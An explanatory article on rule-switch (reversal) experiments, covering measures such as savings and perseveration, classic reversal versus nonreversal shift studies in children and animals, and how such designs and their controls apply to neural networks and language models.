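# Rule-switch experiments: what reversing a learned mapping shows about the learner

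## What a rule-switch experiment is

In a rule-switch experiment, an experimenter trains a learner to give certain responses in certain situations, then changes which responses are correct and records what the learner does next. The learner may be a rat choosing between two levers, a cyclist on a bicycle with reversed steering, or a neural network. The aim is to find out whether the learner has one piece of knowledge that covers all the situations or many separate habits that happen to give the same answers, a difference that an ordinary test score doesn't show.

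Suppose Rosa and Ivan each learn to sort a pack of forty cards into two trays. Every card shows a different object (a boat, a key, a pear) in red or in blue. Red cards belong on the left and blue cards on the right, but the experimenter tells them only whether each card they put down is correct. After a few passes through the pack, both sort all forty without a mistake. The experimenter then reverses the rule without telling them, so that red goes right and blue goes left. Rosa gets three cards wrong, hesitates, and sorts the other thirty-seven correctly, because she had noticed that colour determined the tray. Ivan had memorised the tray for each card, so he gets all forty wrong and has to relearn them one by one before he sorts them correctly on the next pass.

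### The terms, on forty cards

The mapping is the assignment of a correct tray to each card. The switch is the moment when the experimenter changes the mapping, whether or not the change is announced. A switch that turns every response into its opposite, as here, is a reversal. If the experimenter had instead made the size of the drawing count and the colour irrelevant, psychologists would call it a nonreversal shift. Rosa has learned a rule, which is one piece of knowledge that fixes the response for many stimuli, including cards she has never seen. Ivan has done item-by-item learning. He has a separate association for each card, so correcting one leaves the other thirty-nine as they were. The experimenter can tell the two apart more cleanly by giving no information about ten of the cards, called held-out items, after the switch. Rosa will sort those ten by the new mapping and Ivan by the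 old one.

Each card that Ivan puts in its former tray after the switch is an old-rule error, and continuing to make these errors is perseveration. Clinical researchers often count only some of these errors as perseverative. *Feasibility of the Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task as an Outcome Measure*, a study of autistic participants, separates perseverative errors, in which the participant continues with the old choice after the reversal, from regressive errors, in which the participant switches to the new choice but then goes back to the old one.

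The term "perseveration" describes behaviour without specifying its cause. Ivan may put the red boat on the left because the left tray used to be correct for it, or because the right tray used to be incorrect. In *The rat's not for turning*, a review of reversal experiments, Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015) call attraction to the previously rewarded choice "perseverance" and avoidance of the previously unrewarded one "learned non-reward". An ordinary two-choice reversal does not separate the two effects, because the animal faces both choices on every trial.

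Retention is how well the first mapping survives training on the second. Savings is how much faster a learner masters a mapping thanks to earlier training, compared with a fresh learner. The idea comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 measured his memory for nonsense syllables by the time it took to learn them again. If L is the time or number of repetitions needed at first and R the amount needed later, then

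savings = (L − R) / L.

Relearning in half the original time is a saving of 0.5, and relearning that takes as long as the first time is a saving of 0 (Murre and Chessa, 2022, *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*). Murre and Dros (2015) repeated Ebbinghaus' experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*. Lists that had first taken an average of 30.77 repetitions to learn took 16.26 to relearn after twenty minutes, a saving of 0.47 counted in repetitions. After thirty-one days, the figures were 29.44 and 28.23, a saving of 0.04.

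Ebbinghaus compared a learner's performance with that same learner's first attempt. In a switch experiment, this comparison slightly overstates the savings, because some of the speed-up comes from getting used to the procedure rather than from learning the mapping. The comparison is therefore with a newcomer. If a newcomer needs 100 cards to master the reversed mapping and Ivan needs 130, his savings are (100 − 130) / 100, or −0.3, which means his earlier training slowed him down.

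The natural way to measure both retention and relearning speed is the ABA design, in which the learner trains on mapping A, then on its reversal B, then on A again. The two measures need not agree. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trained small image-classifying networks in alternating phases and compared four optimizers, the formulas that turn a network's errors into changes to its weights. The phases used two different pairs of image classes, so there was no reversal. On handwritten digits, one optimizer had by far the best retention and another the fastest relearning. On pictures of clothing, retention fell below 0.001 with all four optimizers, but the networks still relearned at different speeds depending on the optimizer.

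So a score of zero on the old mapping, A, is poor evidence that nothing is left of it. After a full reversal, every correct answer under the new mapping, B, is wrong under A. A learner who has mastered B perfectly and gets no signal of which mapping is in force must therefore score zero on A, whether or not they remember it. Only the third phase, or some cue that A is back, can show whether anything of A survives.

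### Rewriting, relearning and overlay

The question is how much a learner had to change to produce its new responses after a switch.

In rewriting, all the responses depend on one rule, and that rule changes. This is what people mean by "rewriting a deep skill". In relearning, the learner replaces shallow reactions one at a time. These are the ends of a range. For example, a learner who had sorted the forty cards into five groups without noticing that colour determined them all would need about five corrections, which doesn't clearly match either the three expected from rewriting or the forty expected from relearning.

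A third possibility is overlay, in which the learner keeps the old skill intact and adds a small correction. Suppose that Ivan, after his sixth mistake, decides to do the opposite of what he remembers for each card. He still has no idea that colour matters, but his errors stop at once and he puts the ten held-out cards in the correct trays, so his scores look like Rosa's. This is a problem for the whole method, because a change that spreads to every item, as one expects from a rule, can also come from forty memorised reactions plus the word "opposite". Testing Ivan with a red anchor that was never in the pack would reveal the difference, since he has no memorised reaction to it to reverse. Rosa's case is also less clear than it looked, because she may have replaced "red left" with "red right", or she may have kept "red left" and added "now swap".

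Overlay has been observed in trained networks. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what further training does to a network's existing capability. It might transform the capability minimally (for instance, by negating it), delete it, or strengthen a different capability that suits the new task. In small artificial tasks they mostly found the minimal transformation, which they call a wrapper. For example, suppose a network that counts one letter in a string is trained further to count another. If the second letter always appears exactly three more times than the first in the new training strings, the network can keep its old count and add three, which gives the right answer until a string breaks the pattern. When the researchers trained such networks again on some of the original data, the old capability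 returned after a few updates. They used low learning rates, as is usual for further training, and these presumably favour small changes over large ones.

A larger and more recent case closely resembles the example of Rosa and Ivan. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained copies of a nine-billion-parameter language model on correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Afterwards, both solved about 95% of held-out problems. Both then went through ordinary instruction training that did not teach mathematics. The copy trained once on each solution stayed at 94.8%, while the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, and to 59.3% in a harsher version of the later training. From there, five updates on 160 new worked examples closed 98% of the gap between the two copies, so the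 later training had suppressed the skill without erasing it.

Nobody reversed a mapping in that experiment, so it is not a rule switch. It does show that equal scores before a change can be followed by very different results, and that fast recovery suggests something from before the change remains. How strongly it suggests this here is debatable, because Sheikh's method trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so some recovery was possible from the start.

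### Rules and exemplars: the dax and the fep

An experimenter can also test for rule use without switching the mapping. Psychologists distinguish rule-based generalisation, in which the learner classifies a new case by the few features that define the category, from exemplar-based generalisation, in which it compares the new case with remembered examples on all their features. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, built a test that separates the two with a single stimulus.

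The learner sees coloured shapes with invented names. Green things are "dax" and purple things are "fep", and shape is irrelevant, though the learner does not know this. The test stimulus is always a green circle, which never appears in training. The set of examples before it varies.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based learner's answer | Exemplar-based learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
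| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either, depending on whether colour or shape is easier to pick up | either, for the same reason |
| Zero-shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | dax or fep, equally likely |

Partial exposure distinguishes learners who look for a rule from those who compare examples. A learner looking for a rule has seen a diamond and a circle that are both feps, so they conclude that shape does not matter and go by colour. A learner who compares examples finds that the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep, and has no reason to prefer either label. The purple diamond, which let the first learner rule out shape, does not influence the second because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle.

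The zero-shot condition is a baseline to check that the learner has picked up the colour at all. Dasgupta and colleagues subtract accuracy under partial exposure from accuracy in the zero-shot condition. A difference of zero indicates a learner that uses rules, and a larger difference indicates heavier reliance on exemplars. They checked the measure on learners whose tendencies they knew in advance. A simple linear classifier scored zero, a purely similarity-based method scored high, and small neural networks fell in between.

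They then gave a network film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" replacing shape as the irrelevant feature. It scored 84% in the zero-shot condition but only 30.1% under partial exposure, where it had received more information. Exemplars cannot explain the whole drop. An undecided learner would score about 50%, but this network found the word easier to learn than the sentiment (it scored 19.7% under cue conflict), and that preference must account for part of the gap. With photographs of faces, the researchers could compare several pairs of features, and some gap remained even when neither feature was easier to learn.

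Exemplar-based generalisation is similar to item-by-item learning, except that correcting one item also affects items that resemble it. Ivan, as described, learns each card separately. If he generalised from exemplars, correcting his answer for the red boat would also shift his answer for a red ship, and perhaps slightly for a red bath, but not for the blue key. After a switch, the change would therefore spread by resemblance. Dasgupta and colleagues treat rules and exemplars as a continuum in how many features the learner uses, and a learner in the middle should show partial spread.

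People also differ in whether they generalize by similarity or by rule. In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment by Shanks and Darby in which participants learned which foods cause an allergic reaction. The examples followed the rule that foods eaten together have the opposite effect to the same foods eaten singly. When asked about a new pair of foods that had each caused a reaction alone, some participants went by similarity and predicted a reaction, while others applied the rule and predicted none. Taylor and colleagues also warn against inferring a mechanism from such behaviour, because a person can answer a new case correctly either by using general knowledge formed earlier or by recalling several separate memories when asked and combining them.

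### Three kinds of learning

Rosa and Ivan are told only whether they are right or wrong. With two trays, "wrong" reveals the correct answer, but with five it leaves four candidates that the learner has to try. Feedback is similarly limited in reinforcement learning, where an agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. In supervised learning, the trainer supplies the correct answer.

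A neural network usually stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. A training program measures the error on some examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Each adjustment is called an update. Updates can also be based on rewards instead of correct answers. Fine-tuning is further training after a model's main training. Because the same weights are used for many examples, an update made for one card tends to change the responses to others, so a network is rarely a pure item-by-item learner like Ivan.

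In-context learning does not change a language model's weights. If a user puts forty sorted cards into the prompt and asks about the forty-first, the model answers in line with the examples, but this adaptation disappears when the prompt is removed. A rule switch made in the prompt therefore leaves any skill already stored in the weights intact.

Models can also generalise differently depending on whether they take in information through their weights or their prompt. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Small transformers trained from scratch followed the rule when the examples were in their weights but relied on exemplars when the examples were in the prompt. Even with the examples in the prompt, a language model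 with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with a billion was hardly rule-based at all. On a different task, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a model the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The model usually drew inferences from the facts more flexibly when they were in the prompt.

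### The reversal curse is a different matter

The reversal curse, a well-known finding about language models, has a confusingly similar name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" had not learned "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When questions gave the description first, as the training sentences did, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time, but when questions gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time.

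Tests of the reversal curse keep the fact the same and reverse the direction of the question, whereas a rule switch keeps the question the same and changes the correct answer. A model could have a severe reversal curse and still adapt to a switched mapping at once, or have little reversal curse and adapt slowly. The curse also largely disappears when the fact is given in the prompt, where Lampinen and colleagues found that models answered reversed questions almost perfectly.

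Later work on the reversal curse is relevant to switch experiments because it suggests that a model can answer correctly in both directions without having stored a single shared fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that overcome the curse, with at least 99.5% accuracy on the simplest test. The methods worked only if training sometimes required the model to fill in the item that the reversed question asks for. Without that, accuracy fell to 0%. The trained networks represented a fact and its reverse far apart, so they had probably stored the two separately, though the analysis could have missed a more complicated link between them.

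## Choosing what to switch, when and how often

Reversing the mapping for Rosa and Ivan's pack changed the correct tray for every card. An experimenter can learn more by changing only some of the correct responses, because rule learners and item-by-item learners should then find different changes hard. Psychologists worked out most of this method between the 1950s and the 1970s, usually with four stimuli instead of forty cards.

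### Four cups and two kinds of shift

On each trial, the learner sees either a large black cup beside a small white one or a large white cup beside a small black one. The learner picks a cup and finds a reward under it if the choice was correct. At first the large cup is correct. Once the learner picks it reliably, the experimenter either reverses the mapping, so that the small cup is correct, or makes a nonreversal shift, so that the correct cup depends on brightness instead of size.

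| Cup | First mapping (large) | Reversal (small) | Nonreversal shift (black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large black | correct | wrong | correct |
| Large white | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Small black | wrong | correct | correct |
| Small white | wrong | correct | wrong |

The reversal changes the status of all four cups, while the nonreversal shift changes two. An item-by-item learner has twice as much to relearn after the reversal, so it should find the nonreversal shift easier.

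A learner that represents size as a dimension knows that size matters and that large is correct. After a reversal, size still matters, and the learner only has to change which size it prefers. After a nonreversal shift, it has to stop going by size, discover that brightness matters, and learn which brightness is correct. This learner should find the reversal easier, even though the reversal changes more of the answers.

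Kendler and Kendler (1962), in *Vertical and Horizontal Processes in Problem Solving*, called the dimensional account "mediation". On this account, the cup evokes a covert response, something like "size", and the choice depends on that response, not directly on the cup. They called the item-by-item alternative a "single-unit" theory because one link connects stimulus to choice.

Accidental rewards complicate the comparison. After the shift to black, a learner who keeps picking the large cup is still right half the time, which may maintain the old habit and make the nonreversal shift look harder than it is. Buss found in 1953 that college students learned a reversal faster than a nonreversal shift, and he attributed the difference to these rewards. Kenoyer (1967), in *Some Experimental Parameters Affecting Mediation in Concept Learning*, describes how Kendler and D'Amato (1955) addressed the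 problem. They withheld the stimuli whose answer was the same under both mappings until the participant had mastered the rest. Adults still learned the reversal more easily. Buss replied that some accidental reward might remain. But it could only have rewarded a covert response to the dimension, so his objection assumed the mediation it was meant to replace.

Kelleher found in 1956 that rats, unlike students, learned a nonreversal shift more easily than a reversal. Kendler and Kendler expected children to fall between rats and students, and kindergarten children did, on average, take about equally long over both shifts. But children who had been slow to learn the first mapping needed a mean of 24.4 trials for the reversal and 9.0 for the nonreversal shift, while fast learners needed 6.0 and 15.5. The Kendlers concluded that the fast learners were already mediating and the slow learners were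 not. In a further experiment, nursery-school children found the nonreversal shift easier, as rats had.

If the covert response is a word, teaching children the word should help them. The Kendlers had four-year-olds and seven-year-olds name the correct stimulus aloud during the first task, by its size or by its brightness, and then reversed which size was correct. Saying "large" helped the younger children but not the older ones, who presumably supplied the word themselves. Saying "black" made the reversal much harder for the older children. The difference between the ages fell just short of statistical significance. Some children in these studies also announced the correct solution while reaching for the wrong object, a few for many trials in a row, so being able to state a rule is evidently not enough to act on it.

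Kenoyer doubted that the results showed a stage of development, because the experiments with adults had used more dimensions, and sometimes more values on each, than the experiments with rats and children. Two pairs of cups are easy to memorise, but four dimensions with two values each make sixteen objects, which are much easier to learn with a rule. When Kenoyer gave 28 three-year-olds stimuli that varied on four dimensions, over half treated an ambiguous switch as a reversal, and the children required to reverse finished in fewer trials than those required to make a nonreversal shift. These children were as young as the ones who had seemed unable to mediate. It seems that a learner capable of using a rule can still learn item by item when the stimulus set is very small.

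### Attention as a rival to mediation

Zeaman and House proposed in 1963 that attention links the items. In their account, the learner first learns which dimension to attend to and then which value on it to choose, and rewards strengthen both. A reversal is easy for a learner who keeps attending to size. This account closely resembles mediation, and the two differ mainly on which learners have the middle step. The Kendlers held that young children and animals lack it, whereas attention theorists held that every learner has it but that attention and choice change at different speeds.

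If they are right, a slow reversal does not show that the learner lacks a dimension. Medin, in *Subproblem analysis of discrimination shift learning*, repeats Mackintosh's 1965 point that already attending to size helps a learner reverse, but a strong preference for large can hinder the learner more than the attention helps. Reversals might then become more common with age because two learning rates change gradually, a possibility that Norman (1976) examined mathematically in *Optional Shift, and Discrimination Learning with Redundant Relevant Dimensions*.

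Wilson (1970), in *Complex Reversal-Nonreversal Shifts and Concept-Learning Theory*, tested the two accounts with forty Canadian servicemen. The correct category depended on two dimensions, for example "blue square". A reversal could change one value (to "red square") or both ("red circle"), and a nonreversal shift could replace one dimension or both. Counting the new associations, as the Kendlers' theory suggests, predicts that the smaller change will be easier for both kinds of shift, while Zeaman and House's theory predicts that the larger change will be. The men found it easier to reverse one value than two, but easier to replace two dimensions than one, so each theory correctly predicted one of the two results. Reversals as a whole were no easier than nonreversal shifts. The adult advantage on reversals, which was reliable in the four-cup experiments, may therefore not extend to rules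 with more than one relevant feature.

One way to keep old habits out of the comparison is to replace the stimuli at the switch. Suppose squares were correct and circles wrong. The experimenter brings in new shapes and new colours, and makes either diamonds correct, which is an intradimensional shift because shape still counts, or yellow things correct, which is an extradimensional shift. No familiar object remains to trigger its old response, so if the intradimensional shift is easier, something about the dimension itself must have carried over. The price is that the learner can see that something has changed. (Some authors also call a nonreversal shift "extradimensional" when the stimuli stay the same, as they do in the Wisconsin card sorting test.)

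Sirois and Shultz report in *Neural Network Models of Discrimination Shifts* that both preschool children and adults find the intradimensional shift easier. They dispute the older claim that preschoolers find nonreversal shifts easier than reversals. They read the literature as showing that preschoolers learn both equally fast, and they attribute the contrary results to confounded methods.

They also trained simple networks on these tasks, and the results weaken the argument that easy reversal implies a mediating step. The networks had no hidden units, the units between input and output that could act as a mediator. Half of the networks trained until their outputs were within 0.4 of the target, to imitate preschoolers. The other half trained to within 0.01, to imitate adults who rehearse what they have learned. The briefly trained networks needed 4.25 passes through the stimuli for a reversal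 and 4.28 for a nonreversal shift. The thoroughly trained ones needed 6.48 and 10.08. Longer training had tuned the connections to the relevant dimension and away from the irrelevant one, which was enough to produce the adult pattern of faster reversal.

### Scoring each item separately

The total number of trials to mastery doesn't show which items were difficult, so Tighe, Glick and Cole (1971) looked at each pair of stimuli separately, a method they called subproblem analysis. When the correct feature changes from large to black, the correct answer for the pair of large black and small white stays the same. Errors on this unchanged pair are a sign that the learner is using a rule. A learner with a separate habit for each pair has no reason to make them, but a learner with a rule abandons "large" after picking the large white cup and finding nothing, and so picks the small cup in the unchanged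 pair as well.

Graf and Tighe (1971), in *Subproblem analysis of discrimination shift learning in the turtle (Chrysemys picta picta)*, summarise results showing that 63% of the ten-year-olds changed their choice the first time they saw the unchanged pair, even though they had gone unrewarded only on the changed pair. Four-year-olds almost never did so.

Graf and Tighe trained sixteen turtles to choose between patches of light that were orange or red and bright or dim, with hamburger as the reward. When brightness was the relevant dimension, the turtles needed an average of 205 trials for a reversal and 95 for a nonreversal shift. The nonreversal group made no errors on the unchanged pair, and their error rate on the changed pair was about the same as in a full reversal. The nonreversal shift was easier because it reversed one pair instead of two. When hue was the relevant dimension, the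 nonreversal shift was no easier (315 trials against 320), though performance on the unchanged pair stayed near 90% correct.

Tighe and Graf (1972) found a similar result in pigeons, reported in *Subproblem analysis of discrimination shift learning in the pigeon*. The birds chose between red and green keys whose light was steady or flickering. When hue was relevant, they averaged 77.0 errors on a reversal and 35.5 on a nonreversal shift. When flicker was relevant, they averaged 134.5 and 49.5. Five of the eight birds given the nonreversal shift made no errors on the unchanged pair. Tighe and Graf argued that attention theory cannot explain this, because a bird that stops attending to hue should make errors on every pair for a while.

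Medin accepted the argument for animals but thought it premature for children. He simulated an attention model in which the learner always treats both pairs as one problem. The model reproduced both the four-year-olds' good performance on the unchanged pair and the ten-year-olds' poor performance on it. He only had to make the simulated younger children slower to change their choices (a learning rate of 0.15 instead of 0.40). While a learner in this model still attends to size and prefers large, it gets the unchanged pair right and the changed pair wrong, as an item-by-item learner would.

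Medin's way of telling them apart uses only the two accuracy scores. Let C be the probability that the old dimension controls a choice and c the probability that the learner then picks the old value. Let F and f be the same quantities for the new dimension and its correct value. When neither dimension is in control, the learner guesses. Accuracy on the unchanged pair (U) and the changed pair (V) is then

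U = Cc + Ff + (1 − C − F)/2

V = C(1 − c) + Ff + (1 − C − F)/2.

These equations give U − V = C(2c − 1) and U + V = 1 + F(2f − 1). In an experiment with monkeys, U was 0.98 and V was 0.62 in the fourth block of ten trials after the shift. From the sum, F must be at least 0.60, so C is at most 0.40. From the difference, c must then be at least 0.95, or 0.94 once Medin allowed for differences between the monkeys. For the model to fit, the monkeys must have largely stopped attending to the old dimension because it went unrewarded, but still have chosen the old value almost every time they did attend to it. Going unrewarded should have weakened that preference too, and in monkeys given a full reversal it did. Medin rejected the single-problem assumption for every set of animal data he examined, but for none of the data from children. An attention theorist could still reply that the animals attended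 to whole compounds such as "large black", but that is close to item-by-item learning.

### Holding items out

In the subproblem test the learner gets feedback on the unchanged pair, so only the first response to that pair is free of new information. Held-out items give a cleaner test, and the Kendlers came close to using them in an "optional shift". Children first learned that the large cup was correct. They then saw only the large white and small black cups, and the small black one was now correct, so they could have learned either "small" or "black". The experimenters then brought back the other pair and rewarded either choice. The proportion of children who chose the small white cup, as a reversal requires, rose from 37.5% at age three to 62.5% at age ten. Choosing the large black cup is harder to interpret, because the child may have adopted "black" or may have kept the old answer for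 that pair.

A full reversal with eight stimuli avoids the ambiguity. Suppose the objects vary in size, brightness and shape. The learner sees one at a time and presses a left key for large objects and a right key for small ones. After the reversal, the right key is correct for large objects and the left key for small ones. The experimenter gives feedback on only four of the eight objects.

| Object | Before the switch | After the switch | Feedback after the switch |
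|---|---|---|---|
| Large black circle | left | right | yes |
| Large white square | left | right | yes |
| Small black square | right | left | yes |
| Small white circle | right | left | yes |
| Large black square | left | right | none |
| Large white circle | left | right | none |
| Small black circle | right | left | none |
| Small white square | right | left | none |

The choice of objects matters because a learner corrected only on black objects might reasonably conclude that only the rule for black objects had changed. Here the four corrected objects include both sizes, both colours and both shapes, and neither colour nor shape alone predicts the new answers. A learner could still fit the feedback with a more contrived rule, that black circles and white squares go right and everything else goes left. But that rule gives the old answer for all four held-out objects, which distinguishes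 it from a reversal of the size rule.

Once the learner is responding correctly to the four corrected objects, the experimenter records its first response to each of the other four. A learner that has reversed its rule gets all four right, and a strict item-by-item learner gets none. A learner that is merely confused by the switch and guesses has a 1/2 chance of being right on each object, so its chance of getting all four right is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16 (6.25%). That is rather high for a conclusion about one learner. With five held-out objects, the chance would fall to 1/32. With two guessing learners and four objects each, the chance that both get perfect scores would be 1/256.

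These odds assume four independent guesses. A learner who vaguely suspects that everything has been reversed will respond to all the objects alike, so the four responses provide little more evidence than one would. Experimenters can reduce this problem by testing more learners, but not by adding objects.

A perfect score also doesn't show how the learner switched, since Ivan's "do the opposite" would earn one too. Resemblance could contribute as well. Of the three corrected objects that differ from the large black square in only one feature, two now go right and one goes left, so a learner who generalises from exemplars would lean towards the correct answer. Testing whether the learner used a rule requires a new object, like the red anchor, or something like the partial-exposure comparison of Dasgupta and colleagues.

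### How long to train before the switch

Extra practice on a mapping can make it easier to reverse, contrary to what one would expect. Sweller (1972), in *Effects of Initial Discrimination Training on Subsequent Shift Learning*, describes a 1953 experiment in which Reid trained rats to choose between black and white in a Y-shaped maze. One group began the reversal as soon as it had made nine correct choices in ten, another after 50 further trials, and a third after 150. The group with 150 extra trials learned the reversal fastest, a result that became known as the overtraining reversal effect.

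The same rats persisted longest with the old choice, but they reversed faster overall because they spent fewer trials on position habits, such as going left regardless of colour. More perseveration and a faster reversal can therefore occur together, and an experimenter who measured only one would have an incomplete result. Attention theory's explanation is that the extra trials keep strengthening attention to brightness after the preference for black has stopped growing, so the rat is still attending to brightness when it gives up that preference.

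The effect is inconsistent. Tortora (1970), in *Overlearning Reversal in Rats in Spatial Discriminations*, counted over fifty studies in sixteen years and found no theory that fitted them all. Most studies in which rats chose by sight obtained the effect, but most in which they chose by place did not, and in some of those the overtrained rats reversed more slowly. The effect was unreliable even in visual tasks. Sweller lists eight brightness experiments by D'Amato and Schiff that varied the timing, the reward and the strain of rat, and none produced it. In Tortora's own experiments, overtraining slowed the reversal of a turning response in a maze with a long stem and had no effect in one with a short stem. When rats had to go to a particular place, overtraining slowed the reversal with a small reward and sped it up with a large one.

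Sweller's review agreed with Mackintosh that the overtraining reversal effect requires a difficult discrimination and a large reward. His experiments suggest that the need for a difficult discrimination depends partly on when overtraining is taken to begin. By the time a rat makes nine correct choices in ten on an easy task, it may already have had the equivalent of overtraining. When Sweller used a much laxer criterion on an easy task, rats trained beyond it reversed faster than those switched on reaching it. Similarly, people given a task that used numbers reversed in one trial after training to a conventional criterion, but took longer if they were stopped very early. Using the same criterion therefore does not guarantee the same depth of learning across tasks or kinds of learner. An experimenter who wants to compare them would do better to switch different groups after different amounts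 of training than to rely on a single criterion.

Much more practice can make reversal extremely slow. In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) had adults search rapidly changing displays for letters. The targets always came from one set of consonants (B to L) and the distractors from another (Q to Z). After 2,100 trials, the sets changed places. Participants were told about the change and could have stated the new rule, but they needed nearly 1,000 trials just to regain their accuracy as beginners.

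This conflicts less with Reid's result than it may seem to, because the rats could keep attending to brightness after the reversal. But no visible feature separates the two sets of consonants, so practice presumably made each target letter catch the eye, and after the switch those letters were all distractors. Long training may help a reversal when it strengthens something that both mappings share, and hinder it when it strengthens only the responses that have to change.

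### How often to switch

In serial reversal, an experimenter reverses the mapping repeatedly. Even after the first reversal, learning differs from initial learning in more than which answers are correct. In *Unique Features of Stimulus-Based Probabilistic Reversal Learning* (2021), rats chose between two stimuli that were rewarded with different probabilities. The model that best described their choices had higher learning rates after the reversal than before it, although the rats also perseverated more at the beginning.

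Many animals improve over a long series of reversals. Kendler and Kendler cite rats that ended up making only one error after each reversal in a T-shaped maze, the fewest possible when nothing signals the change. Fish improved slightly, and isopods, the group that includes woodlice, did not improve. The Kendlers were tempted to see an evolutionary scale in these results, but they noted that each species had needed a different procedure. In *Multiple Reversal Olfactory Learning in Honeybees*, Mota and Giurfa (2010) trained honeybees with two odours, only one of them rewarded, and then switched the rewarded odour three times. Some bees coped with the reversals but got no better at them. By the end they tended to respond to both odours, as if averaging their past experience with each.

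*The Formation of Learning Sets* (Harlow, 1949) shows more clearly what an animal learns as it improves. Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which covered food. The first choice on a new pair could only be a guess, but over the last 112 problems the monkeys were right more than 90% of the time on the second choice. What they had learned about earlier objects couldn't help, since each pair was new. They had learned to use the last outcome, staying with an object that brought food and otherwise taking the other one. Harlow called this kind of learned ability a learning set.

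The same habit works for reversals. An animal that stays after a reward and shifts after a failure makes one error at each switch, and needs no lasting knowledge of which object is correct. The Kendlers similarly explained serial reversal by proposing that an unrewarded choice becomes a cue, and the animal gradually learns how to respond to it. Older children and adults, by contrast, reverse quickly without such training.

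Whether this skill develops also depends on how thoroughly the learner masters each mapping. Sweller gave people a series of nonreversal shifts that called for similar concepts. Those who had to meet a high criterion before moving on learned each new task faster than the one before, while those who had to meet only a low criterion eventually could not solve the shifts.

Serial reversal can even create the spread to other items that the held-out test measures. Vaughan (1988), in *Formation of Equivalence Sets in Pigeons*, arbitrarily divided forty photographs of trees into two sets of twenty. Pecking brought food only for pictures in one set, and Vaughan swapped the sets from time to time. At first the pigeons had to relearn each picture separately. After many reversals, they needed only the first few pictures of a session to respond correctly to the rest.

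Staying after a reward and shifting after a failure on each picture separately cannot explain this result, because the birds had not yet seen the later pictures under the new mapping. No visible feature separated the sets, and the pictures within a set shared only a history of changing together. The pigeons had come to treat each set as a group, or perhaps, like Ivan with his "opposite", they had learned to reverse all their memorised answers when the first few failed. In either case, a test of the later pictures after the hundredth reversal would show the change spreading to every item, even though the original training had contained no rule to learn. To find out what that training produced, an experimenter has to rely on the first reversal, because later ones increasingly measure what the learner has picked up from being reversed.

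## Controls and scores

Suppose a learner's accuracy falls from 96% before the switch to 40% after it. The old mapping may not account for the whole 56-point drop. The experiment needs a separate control for each of the other possible causes: the new mapping might be harder, the learner might have been tiring anyway, unfamiliar material might have slowed it down, or the learner might never have taken in the new rule.

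### Comparison groups

A fresh learner, trained on mapping B but never on mapping A, shows how hard B is without the earlier training. If fresh learners also reach only 40% after the same amount of practice, training on A has done no harm. The fresh learner should first practise the procedure on unrelated stimuli, so that both learners are used to it.

A no-switch group stays on mapping A while the others move to B, to control for fatigue, boredom and anything else that changes with time. If this group falls from 96% to 90% over the same trials, the switch accounts for at most 50 points of the switched group's 56-point drop. With a language-model agent, the experimenter can branch one schedule into a switched and a stable version, as Ye (2026) does in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*.

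### Novelty cost and conflict cost

A control condition with unfamiliar symbols separates the effect of a new mapping from that of an old meaning. For example, suppose a language model reads definitions of the symbols and then works out short sums.

| Arm | What the prompt defines | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "+" means add, "−" means subtract | 96% |
| Novel | two unknown characters mean add and subtract | 85% |
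| Swapped | "+" means subtract, "−" means add | 40% |

novelty cost = standard − novel = 96 − 85 = 11 points

conflict cost = novel − swapped = 85 − 40 = 45 points

The model has to apply the supplied definitions in both the novel and the swapped arm, but only the swapped arm's symbols have another meaning that can interfere. Without the novel arm, the experimenter would attribute all 56 points to the old meaning. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used all three arms with programming symbols. A model may split a rare character into several tokens, the pieces of text it processes, which makes the prompt longer and perhaps harder. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) therefore used novel symbols of one token each in a similar test.

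The subtraction is only as good as the arms. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four language models classify political events in news reports by a codebook, a list of category names with definitions. With the detailed version of the codebook, average accuracy was 0.619. When neutral names such as LABEL_1 replaced names such as PROTEST, the score was 0.519, and when the original names changed places among the definitions, it was 0.081. The simple subtraction gives a novelty cost of 0.10 and a conflict cost of about 0.44. (The second and third figures are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, so the novelty cost is only approximate.)

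Both drops in score are hard to interpret. The name PROTEST carries information about the category, so removing it takes away information as well as familiarity. He and colleagues also left some original names in the instructions and definitions, and original output examples in the swapped prompts, so the swapped prompts partly contradicted themselves. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these contradictions from the effect of the names' familiar meanings. Researchers building a swapped condition can guard against this problem by searching the whole prompt for remnants of the old mapping.

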